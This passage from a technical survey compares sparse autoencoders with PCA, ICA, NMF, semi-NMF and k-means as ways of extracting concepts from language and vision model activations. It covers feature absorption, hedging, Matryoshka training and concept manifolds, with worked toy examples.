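| $u_1$ and $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The second dictionary needs one active atom for "short" instead of two, so both an L1 penalty and a limit on active atoms favor it. Absorption needs no extra atom, unlike the French contracts in the earlier example, which needed a third because French and legal text also occur separately. A one-pass encoder can also implement absorption exactly by using $u_1 - u_2$ as the first atom's encoder row, which gives a score of 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The first atom's direction still matches "starts with S" perfectly, but the atom is not active on "short".

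Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four atoms on four artificial concepts. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and recovered the other two.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using first letters because the right answer is unambiguous. One Gemma Scope SAE has an atom that looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an atom catches more of the right tokens and fewer wrong ones). This atom is not active on "short", but an atom for variants of that word is. The second atom overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main atom does, but it is active about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Setting the second atom to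 zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the atom's overlap with the "starts with S" direction, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

That last test is convincing evidence that the narrow atom had taken over representing the broad concept for this word. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main atoms do not activate at all and one other atom dominates. Someone who names an atom from its strongest examples would never notice the inputs where the concept is present but the atom fails to activate.

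The cause may not always be a neat hierarchy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, reexamined first letters in 36 SAEs for the same model. For each letter, they took the most selective atom that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. It closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of these atoms seemed to mean something like "this letter near the start". The one for B, for example, also covered "getBean" and "listBox". In one SAE, the atom for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them were covered by an atom for the fragment "st". Because that atom also covers "estanding", it overlaps with "starts with S" rather than being a special case of it, and neither atom has the boundary a person would choose.

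### Too few atoms

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, but shrinking the dictionary brings the opposite problem, called *hedging*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE without enough atoms for every concept mixes correlated concepts together. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, rather than the sparsity rule.

In the simplest case that Chanin and colleagues study, the SAE has one atom for two concepts. A broad concept $u_1$ occurs a quarter of the time. A narrower one, $u_2$, occurs in 20% of those cases and never without $u_1$. Ideally the atom would be $u_1$, but then the SAE would not reconstruct $u_2$ at all, and the average squared error would be 0.2 per occurrence of $u_1$. Tilting the atom toward $u_2$ slightly increases the error when $u_1$ occurs alone and greatly reduces it when both occur. If we leave out the offset $b$,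 the best direction is proportional to $u_1 + 0.24\,u_2$, which lowers the average error to 0.153. The SAE they trained mixed about a quarter of $u_2$ into both its encoder and its decoder.

The single direction that best reconstructs the activations is their first principal component (measured from zero instead of from their mean). Having too few atoms therefore pushes an SAE toward blending concepts together, as PCA does.

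A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted atom is active on exactly the same inputs as the correct one. If the two concepts are correlated but $u_2$ sometimes occurs alone, a strong enough penalty restores the correct atom. If they tend not to occur together, the atom includes a negative amount of $u_2$ whatever the penalty. If they are independent, the atom contains no $u_2$, and the offset $b$ includes the missing concept in proportion to its frequency. Adding a second atom removes hedging for correlated concepts, but for a nested pair it replaces hedging with absorption.

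To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old atoms moved within the space spanned by the new ones. If an old atom had partly represented a concept that lacked its own atom, it should lose that component once the concept has one. In one case, a new atom represented HTML style sheets, and the old atom that lost the largest component to it was the one for "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link style sheets.

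All the SAEs tested on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, showed some hedging. They ranged from 128 to 65,536 atoms, and hedging was much higher in those with 4,096 atoms or fewer. Part of this trend may come from the measure, which adds 64 atoms to each SAE and so enlarges the smallest dictionary by half but the largest by only 0.1%. But the toy example gives good reason to expect more hedging in smaller SAEs.

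This complicates fair comparisons with PCA or ICA. Giving the SAE the same number of atoms as either method limits it to at most 2,304 for this model, well inside the range where hedging is worst. PCA also minimizes squared error and blends correlated concepts, so the limit isn't unfair to SAEs as such. But if the small SAE's atoms turn out no clearer than PCA's axes, we learn little about the much larger SAEs that people use, because a large SAE isn't simply a small one with extra atoms.

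### Atoms made of other atoms

Between these extremes there might still be a right size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They trained SAEs of eight sizes on the residual stream of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. Five of them are:

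| Atoms | Expansion factor | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 2 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 24,576 | 32 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As expected, the error falls with every increase in size. To find out what the extra atoms contribute, Leask and colleagues inserted atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the error fell, the atom carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE mostly reduced the error. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in the second SAE were new compared with the first. One responds to the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart among the first SAE's 768 atoms. The other 879 atoms represent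 roughly the same information as those 768. So at this end of the size range, doubling the dictionary mostly added information that the smaller one lacked.

In a large dictionary, sparsity favors one atom for a common combination, such as French contracts, over separate atoms for its parts. If a network stores three colors and three shapes, an SAE can use nine atoms for the combinations, such as "blue square", although the network stores only six concepts. With ten colors and ten shapes, it could use 100 atoms for 20 concepts.

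To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 atom directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-atoms and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-atoms including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with E. In a multiple-choice test, a language model given only descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time. The meta-atoms also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the larger dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of atoms from a smaller one.

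The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the atom directions, which is a lot for four active units but leaves 45% that coarser parts don't account for. Some of the 55% may also come from splitting, since a hundred atoms for "the" would share a component however specific the rest of each one was. And later layers might well process Einstein as a single unit. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a big enough dictionary converges on a list of true features, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

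### Training several sizes at once

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, avoids the choice by training several dictionaries inside one another. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), the atoms have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_i}\|_2^2$$

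Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m_i$ atoms, and a further loss term keeps atoms from becoming permanently inactive. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes $m_i$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 atoms must reconstruct the input as well as they can without the others, which favors broad concepts, and later atoms can specialize.

In the example of "short", suppose the atom for "starts with S" belongs to the smallest dictionary and the atom for "short" doesn't. If the first atom is active on "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1, from the missing $u_2$. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption now increases this error, and the increase can outweigh the gain in sparsity. This discourages absorption only when the broad atom belongs to a dictionary that excludes the narrow one.

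At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar TopK-style SAE. It needed one atom per first letter on average, while the TopK-style SAE needed three. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's atoms, compared with 55% for the TopK-style SAE's, so the Matryoshka atoms share less with one another. However, the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues argue that some loss of reconstruction is expected, because part of an ordinary SAE's advantage comes from the splitting and absorption they wanted to prevent. If they are right, an SAE with lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily have better concepts.

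The smallest dictionary here is undercomplete, with 2,048 atoms for 2,304 dimensions, so hedging returns. *Feature Hedging* shows that the inner dictionaries behave like narrow SAEs and mix correlated concepts into their atoms. For nested concepts, hedging adds some of the narrow concept to the broad atom's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some, so the two effects can partly cancel. In a toy model, they canceled almost perfectly when the inner dictionaries were given less weight in the loss. On Gemma 2 2B, this change improved several, but not all, benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. No single set of weights can balance every pair of concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee that the same atoms recur across runs or sparsity levels.

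### What an encoder can pick out

Some concepts cannot be represented by a single atom at any dictionary size. A ReLU atom is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network stores temperature along a single direction, with cold at $-1$, lukewarm at 0 and hot at 1. No ReLU atom can be active on lukewarm alone, because the side of the boundary that contains lukewarm also contains cold or hot.

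*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on which concepts the atoms of several kinds of SAE can match. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms can match only concepts that a flat boundary separates from everything else. TopK atoms compete, so the region where one is active can have a more complicated shape, and they can match concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of atoms for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

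Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that a line couldn't. In another test, the clusters filled between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$, the number of active atoms, exceeded that cluster's dimension. They also designed an SAE that compares each activation with a set of stored points and varies the number of active atoms. It reached an F1 of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. However, the clusters were mutually exclusive, which favors a method based on distance. Concepts in text usually overlap, which the test doesn't cover.

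Atoms that can't isolate a concept alone may be able to do so together. In the temperature example, one atom can be active on everything except cold and another on everything except hot, so only lukewarm activates both. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite group of atoms in a ReLU SAE can be jointly active on a concept and nothing else exactly when no other activation lies in or arbitrarily close to the smallest convex region containing all of the concept's activations. Otherwise, adding atoms can't help. They expect this problem especially with nested concepts, where a narrow concept has to be separated from the rest of a broader one.

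Their experiments measured how many atoms it takes to match a concept. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the F1 of a ReLU SAE rose from 0.41 with one atom to 0.89 with seven. They then searched for the group of atoms that best matched each of ten image classes and each of the five star ratings in Yelp reviews. The best groups were larger when L0, the average number of atoms active per input, was higher (the rank correlation averaged about 0.8). At higher L0, each atom is active on more inputs, so it takes more atoms to single out a class. At similar L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need smaller groups (a rank correlation of −0.68 for images and −0.40 for reviews). For TopK SAEs, the expansion factor made almost no difference. L0 therefore seems to matter at least as much as dictionary size for whether one atom stands for one concept, so comparing two SAEs by size alone can be misleading.

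### Concepts that form a curve

Days of the week, colors and years vary along a loop or a line, and networks tend to store them that way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows such curves and surfaces, called *manifolds*, in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along a manifold, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the manifold's shape.

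An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. It can use four atoms, one at each end of two perpendicular axes, and rebuild every point exactly with at most two of them active. It can also place many atoms around the circle and activate only the one nearest each point. With the second method, 12 evenly spaced atoms leave an FVU of 0.023, and 24 leave 0.006. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always use more atoms for a single circle. The number of atoms therefore depends on how much precision the dictionary size allows, even though the network has only one concept.

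Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with expansion factors of 8 and 16. None used a small, fixed group of atoms to represent a whole manifold. Reconstructing a manifold took many more atoms than it has dimensions, and most atoms responded to one part of it. For the days of the week, atoms were selective for particular days. For years, some atoms tracked the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Counting each of these atoms as a concept would be misleading, as it would be for the transcoder atoms that track position in a line of text.

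They also suggest that retrained SAEs learn different atoms because two runs can divide the same curve at different points. This fits the earlier finding that unstable atoms in GPT-2 span recurring subspaces, but it can't explain much of the instability when the curve is a circle in a plane. If two runs each place four or more evenly spaced atoms around the circle, every atom in one run is within 45 degrees of an atom in the other. That corresponds to a cosine of at least about 0.7, which was enough to count as a match in that study. The explanation therefore applies mainly to curves or surfaces that spread over more dimensions.

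Bhalla and colleagues had more success finding atoms that belong together by using statistics on which atoms tend to be active together and which tend not to be than by comparing their directions. Comparing directions doesn't work well because atoms on different parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. The statistics recovered the groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. PCA shows many of the same shapes with only two or three axes because Bhalla and colleagues applied it to sentences that, unlike ordinary text, vary mainly in one known concept.

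## What counts as a concept in PCA, ICA, matrix factorization and clustering

PCA can show the days of the week as a circle on two axes because it lets every activation use every axis, by any amount and with either sign, whereas SAE training penalizes each active atom. PCA, ICA, matrix factorization and clustering also impose different constraints from one another, which determine what their atoms can represent.

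Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat most of these methods as versions of one problem. Put $n$ activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. Each method looks for a matrix $Z$ of atoms and a matrix $Y$ of codes, one column per activation, that minimize the squared error $\|A - ZY\|^2$. (Here $Z$ is what earlier formulas called $D$, and each column of $Y$ is a code.) The methods differ in their constraints:

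| Method | Atoms (columns of $Z$) | Codes (columns of $Y$) |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | perpendicular, unit length | any numbers |
| Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) | no negative entries | no negative entries |
| Semi-NMF | any vectors | no negative entries |
| K-means clustering | any vectors | a single 1, and zeros elsewhere |
| SAE | any vectors | few nonzero entries, computed by an encoder |

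ICA doesn't fit this scheme because it needs an objective other than squared error. With $d$ linearly independent atoms and unrestricted codes, every choice of axes reconstructs the activations perfectly, so squared error can't distinguish ICA's solution from the others.

### PCA: perpendicular axes of greatest variance

PCA subtracts the mean activation and takes as its first atom the unit vector $u$ along which the activations vary most. If $C$ is their covariance matrix, this vector maximizes $u^\top C u$. Each later atom maximizes the same quantity among unit vectors perpendicular to all earlier ones. A concept in PCA is an axis extending in both directions from the mean, and its importance is the variance of the activations along it.

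PCA ranks directions by variance, so it tends to rank common concepts above rare ones. A concept that adds 1 unit along its direction on 0.1% of tokens has a variance of about 0.001. A concept that adds only 0.07 units on half of tokens has a slightly larger variance, so it would rank higher. Keeping only the top components will therefore discard many rare concepts, even if they are strong when they occur.

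PCA also misses anything that doesn't vary. Fel and colleagues extract concepts from images of one class at a time. They note that if every dog picture shows a dog's head, the head contributes no variance and PCA may treat it as unimportant. An SAE can have the same problem, because its offset $b$ can absorb whatever is constant. Fel and colleagues also note that PCA can reconstruct impossible activations, such as negative values for neurons after a ReLU.

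The requirement that atoms be perpendicular is harder to justify. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's concepts can correlate and overlap, and that much of what researchers want to know depends on context, which overall variance doesn't capture. PCA still finds the best subspace for reconstruction, and researchers can choose other axes inside it. *SCoCCA* (2026) describes one way to do this, *Varimax*, which keeps the top $k$ components and rotates them together so that the large weights concentrate in fewer places. This changes the candidate concepts without changing the reconstruction.

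### ICA: directions with unusual distributions

ICA also starts from the mean and the covariance, but it uses them only to remove what PCA would find. It centers the activations and then *whitens* them by rotating them onto their principal axes and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so variance no longer distinguishes one axis from another, and ICA only has to choose a rotation. According to Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, whitening solves about half the problem, because a rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, while an arbitrary matrix has $d^2$.

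ICA chooses the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The reason comes from the central limit theorem. A sum of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so a direction that mixes several concepts should look more Gaussian than a direction that isolates one. FastICA, the most common algorithm, measures the difference with a smooth function such as $G(u) = \log\cosh u$. In one standard form, its objective is

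$$\max_{WW^\top = I}\ \sum_j \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G(w_j \cdot \tilde{x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G(\nu)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a whitened activation, $w_j$ is a row of the rotation $W$, and $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-cosh function grows slowly, so a few extreme activations affect it less than they affect *kurtosis*, an older measure based on fourth powers.

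To find one component, FastICA starts with a random unit vector $w$ and repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{x}\tanh(w \cdot \tilde{x})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \tanh^2(w \cdot \tilde{x})\big]\,w$$

After each update, the algorithm rescales $w$ to unit length, and it stops when $w$ no longer changes except in sign. To find several components at once, it updates all the rows of $W$ and then replaces $W$ with $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$, which makes the rows perpendicular again and keeps them from converging on the same direction.

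If the activations are mixtures of independent concepts, these directions isolate the concepts, under the conditions given earlier. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that if the activations aren't such mixtures, the algorithm still returns the directions with the least Gaussian projections. For language models, it seems safer to read an ICA component as a direction along which activations have an unusual distribution, without assuming that it matches a concept.

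Rare concepts have unusual distributions. Suppose a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. If it is present 1% of the time, its excess kurtosis is about 95, compared with 0 for a Gaussian. If it is present half the time, its excess kurtosis is −2, so ICA can find it too, although a sparsity rule would do little to favor it. Between these frequencies, kurtosis falls to zero for a concept present 21% of the time, and the log-cosh measure falls to zero at about 22.5%. ICA can then find that concept only as the direction left over after it has found the others.

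Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, adapted FastICA to language models. They justify this by arguing that an interpretable direction should be selective, responding to some contexts but not most, and that selectivity makes a distribution non-Gaussian. They scale every activation to unit length before centering, because a few tokens with very large activations otherwise make the algorithm slow or unstable. This scaling removes an activation's overall magnitude and keeps only the relative sizes of its components.

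### Reading a component and writing it back

An ICA component consists of two vectors, one for measuring how much of the component an activation contains and one for adding the component to an activation. The two vectors differ whenever the concepts' directions aren't perpendicular.

Suppose two independent concepts, French and legal text, have directions 60 degrees apart, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. An activation with amounts $s_1$ and $s_2$ is $x = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2$. The inner product of $x$ with $a_1$ is $s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_2$, which overstates how French a legal text is. The inner product of $x$ with $r_1 = (1, -1/\sqrt{3})$ is exactly $s_1$, because $r_1$ is perpendicular to $a_2$. Adding $a_1$ to an activation raises French by 1 without changing legal text. Adding $r_1$ instead raises French by $4/3$ and lowers legal text by $2/3$.

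Liu and Han call the two sets of vectors the reading map and the writing map. If $K$ is the whitening matrix, they are

$$R = WK, \qquad D = R^{\dagger}$$

where $R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, which is the ordinary inverse when there are $d$ components. The rows of $R$ give the scores, which Liu and Han use to find the texts that activate a component most. The columns of $D$ are the atoms, which they use to change activations and to compare ICA with SAEs. Comparing a row of $R$ with an SAE's decoder direction would mix up the two roles.

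PCA uses the same vector to encode and decode a concept, because its atoms are perpendicular and have unit length. An SAE has separate encoder rows and decoder columns, as ICA does, but it learns both in training. They needn't be inverses of each other, and feature absorption depends on this.

ICA does not determine a component's sign, so Liu and Han label its two sides separately. The labels may differ, in which case one component combines two patterns that may have nothing in common except lying at opposite ends of the same direction.

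### NMF and semi-NMF: parts that add up

NMF requires both the atoms and the codes to be nonnegative, so a concept is a part that can only add to the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues contrast these parts with the holistic patterns PCA returns, where one component can cancel what another has added. Barez and colleagues note that the factorization is unique under certain conditions, including that every concept has at least one nearly pure example.

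NMF suits neurons after a ReLU, but it can't represent activations with negative coordinates, such as those in the residual stream. Splitting each coordinate into two, one for its positive part and one for its negative part, removes the negative values but changes which activations are sums of others. In the plane, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $v_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ becomes $(0, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0)$, and these add up to $(1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0)$. But the network's activation for French legal text, $v_1 + v_2$, becomes $(\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}, 0)$, so it no longer equals the sum of the activations for French and legal text.

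Semi-NMF avoids this problem by keeping only the codes nonnegative:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, fit it by alternating between two updates. With the codes fixed, the best atoms come from ordinary least squares:

$$Z = AY^\top (YY^\top)^{-1}$$

With the atoms fixed, they multiply each coefficient by a factor that can't be negative:

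$$Y_{ij} \leftarrow Y_{ij}\sqrt{\frac{(Z^\top A)^+_{ij} + \big((Z^\top Z)^- Y\big)_{ij}}{(Z^\top A)^-_{ij} + \big((Z^\top Z)^+ Y\big)_{ij}}}$$

Here $M^+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix $M$, $M^-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries, and both set all other entries to zero. Roughly, the terms in the numerator increase an atom's coefficient, and those in the denominator decrease it. For example, if there is a single unit-length atom and the activation equals it, repeated updates take a coefficient from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.71, 0.84 and so on toward 1. If the activation points the opposite way, the numerator is zero, so the update sets the coefficient to zero.

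Ding and colleagues proved that this update never increases the error. However, because it works by multiplication, a coefficient that is zero stays zero. They start from the codes of a k-means clustering, which are mostly zeros, so they add 0.2 to every entry.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-NMF to the neurons inside an MLP. Each atom is a list of weights on neurons, so a concept is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Multiplying the atom by the MLP's output weights gives the direction that the group writes to the residual stream. After updating the atoms, the method keeps only the largest weights in each one and sets the others to zero.

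Shafran and colleagues' method limits how many neurons define each concept. Unlike an SAE, it does not limit how many concepts describe a token, so a token's code can use every concept, provided that no coefficient is negative.

The semi-NMF decompositions used 100 to 400 atoms. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so 400 atoms give an expansion factor of about 0.03. With so few, each atom has to cover a fairly broad pattern. Applying semi-NMF again to the atoms themselves merges them further. For example, atoms for JavaScript and Python combine into one for programming, whereas SAE atoms split into narrower ones as the SAE grows. The atoms for the days of the week share a core of neurons, and each also has some of its own. An SAE trained on the residual stream can't show this overlap directly, because its atoms aren't combinations of neurons.

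Semi-NMF has no encoder. The matrix $Y$ shows which tokens contributed to each atom, but only for the tokens in $A$. For new activations, one can fit nonnegative coefficients by least squares, which *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models* (2026) does for ordinary NMF. Shafran and colleagues instead test an atom on new text by taking its cosine with each token's activation. This is simpler, but it scores each atom separately and, unlike least squares, doesn't account for overlap between atoms, so an atom can score well just because it overlaps with another one that is present.

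### K-means: one prototype per activation

K-means assigns each activation to the nearest of $k$ centers, moves each center to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each center is an atom, and an activation's code only indicates which cluster it belongs to. A concept is a prototype, a typical activation that many real ones resemble.

Fel and colleagues see an advantage in this because a center lies where activations are concentrated, so the reconstruction usually looks like something the network produces. The drawback is that each activation can have only one concept. K-means must assign a French contract to either a French cluster or a legal-text cluster, unless it has a separate cluster for French contracts. Ten concepts that can each be present or absent independently have 1,024 combinations. Ten atoms can describe all of them with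 sums, but k-means needs 1,024 clusters to do so exactly.

K-means can represent some concepts that no single ReLU atom can, such as lukewarm in the earlier temperature example, because a cluster can lie between two others.

K-means and matrix factorization are also closely related. Ding and colleagues derived semi-NMF from k-means by letting the entries of the code take any nonnegative value instead of only 0 or 1. In *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Clustering*, Kim and Park similarly relaxed k-means to get NMF, then added a sparsity constraint on the codes to make NMF behave more like clustering.

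A small example from Ding and colleagues shows how much the constraints can change the atoms. They factored seven points in five dimensions that form two clusters. Semi-NMF with two atoms had an error of 0.27944, almost the same as the 0.27940 of an unconstrained factorization, and its codes agreed with the k-means clusters. But its atoms were 0.53 away from the cluster centers after rescaling. A version that required each atom to be a weighted average of data points got within 0.08 of the centers, but its error rose to 0.30877. Someone who wants atoms that resemble real activations might well prefer this version despite its higher error.

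The atoms and codes can also come from different methods. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) clusters the activations of vision models and uses the cluster centers as atoms. It then computes the codes by lasso regression, which minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty. Each activation can therefore combine several centers in different amounts, even though the clustering step assigned it to only one.

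### The three vectors under each method

We can see these differences with the three vectors in the plane, where we know the right answer. Suppose exactly one vector is active at a time, with strength 1 or 2, and each combination of vector and strength is equally common. The activations are then $v_1$, $2v_1$, $v_2$, $2v_2$, $v_3$ and $2v_3$. A good method should return three concepts and distinguish the two strengths.

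| Method | Atoms | FVU | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2 | 0 | 5/3 to 2 |
| ICA | 2 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Semi-NMF | 2 | just above 1/6 | 4/3 |
| K-means | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Nonnegative sparse code | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The variance is 1.25 in every direction, so any two perpendicular directions are a correct PCA solution. In a finite sample, random variation would determine which pair PCA returns, and another sample would give different axes.

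ICA does a little better. Whitening only changes the scale here, and kurtosis is −0.96 in every direction, so neither helps to pick out the three vectors. The log-cosh objective depends on direction, but it has three equally good solutions, each with one axis along one of the three vectors and the other axis perpendicular to it. These solutions score only about 2% higher than the worst ones, so finding them reliably would take a lot of data.

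Suppose ICA places its first axis along $v_1$. The positive side of that axis is then active only on French. The two sides of the other axis are active on legal text and on recipes, respectively, so the scores do separate all three concepts, and they also preserve the strengths. The atoms don't. The second atom points along $(0, 1)$, which is 30 degrees away from $v_2$, and writing pure legal text takes a negative amount of the first atom as well. ICA can therefore give each of the three vectors its own detector, but not its own atom. (Scaling the activations to unit length first, as Liu and Han do, would erase the strengths in this example, since only one concept is active at a time.)

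Two-atom semi-NMF can't reconstruct the data exactly, because nonnegative sums of two atoms fill a wedge narrower than 180 degrees, and no such wedge contains all three vectors. With atoms along $v_1$ and $v_2$, it loses $v_3$ completely and has an FVU of 1/3. Spreading the atoms on either side of $v_1$ lowers the error. As the angle between them approaches 180 degrees, the FVU approaches 1/6 without reaching it, so no best solution exists. The codes also become hard to interpret. When each atom is 89 degrees from $v_1$, representing $v_1$ takes about 29 units of each, and nearly all of this cancels. Nonnegative codes still allow this cancellation because the atoms can have negative entries.

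K-means with three clusters places its centers along the right three directions, at $1.5v_1$, $1.5v_2$ and $1.5v_3$. It reconstructs weak and strong French as the same medium French, which accounts for the whole error. Six clusters would remove the error, but weak French and strong French would count as different concepts. Computing new coefficients for the three centers, as in the lasso approach, would recover the strengths, apart from some shrinkage.

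With a third atom, semi-NMF reconstructs everything, but its objective doesn't determine which atoms it finds. The dictionary $-v_1, -v_2, -v_3$ also has zero error, since $v_1 = (-v_2) + (-v_3)$. A sparsity rule selects $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ because they need one active atom per activation instead of two, and the single coefficient records the strength. The example suits this method because a nonnegative sparse code assumes one concept at a time with a positive strength.

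### Dense and signed factors

PCA or ICA would be a better fit if every token had some value on the earlier scale from informal to formal. Either method needs one signed number for this factor, while a ReLU SAE with its offset at the middle of the scale needs two opposite atoms, one of which is active on nearly every token. In a TopK SAE with $k = 64$, ten such factors would take up ten of the 64 active atoms allowed per token, leaving 54 for everything else. An L1 penalty doesn't limit the number of active atoms, but it shrinks all their values and sets the smallest ones to zero.

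An SAE can also split such a factor into narrower atoms, such as legal formality and academic formality, and someone who inspects them one by one could miss that they share a scale. ICA shows the opposite tendency. In Liu and Han's example, a sentence about a visit to a bank, one ICA component stays active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE atoms mostly peak on single tokens.

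Sparsity, like variance or non-Gaussianity, is an assumption about what concepts are like. It seems reasonable for concepts such as Arabic script or a particular person's name, which most texts don't contain, but much less so for length, position or tone, which every text has. A network probably represents both kinds of concept, and if so, none of these methods has the right definition for all of them.

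### Which methods can be overcomplete

PCA and standard ICA can't have more than $d$ atoms, because PCA's directions must be perpendicular and ICA's must be perpendicular after whitening. Splitting each component into its positive and negative parts gives up to $2d$ nonnegative scores, but no new axes. Overcomplete versions of ICA exist, and Liu and Han list them as a possible next step.

In practice, ICA may return even fewer components. Liu and Han first try to fit $d$ components, and if too few converge, they halve the number and try again, down to a minimum of 16. A layer with fewer ICA components doesn't necessarily have fewer concepts, since the algorithm may just have converged less well there.

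K-means has no such limit. It can use as many clusters as there are distinct activations, and three clusters in the plane are more atoms than dimensions. Matrix factorization can also have any number of atoms, but plain semi-NMF stops being informative once it has more than $d$. With nonnegative coefficients, $d + 1$ atoms are enough to reach every direction, and any set that does so has zero error, whatever its atoms represent. A factorization with more than $d$ atoms therefore needs another constraint, such as sparse codes.

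Fel and colleagues point out that methods for image models usually extract concepts separately for each class, and that the combined dictionary is typically overcomplete. For example, extracting 20 concepts for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, would give 20,000 atoms for the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet50's penultimate layer. Each factorization is undercomplete only because it describes a single class.

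Comparisons with SAEs often give the older methods exactly $d$ atoms. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) does this for vectors that summarize satellite images. PCA, ICA and NMF get 64 or 128 components, one per dimension, while the SAEs have 512 to 2,048 atoms. The setup is meant to test whether a change of axes is enough to make the vectors interpretable or whether it takes a sparse, overcomplete dictionary. PCA and ICA can't have more than $d$ components, but NMF can, so its results there don't show what a larger factorization could do.

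## Comparing reconstruction between large and small dictionaries

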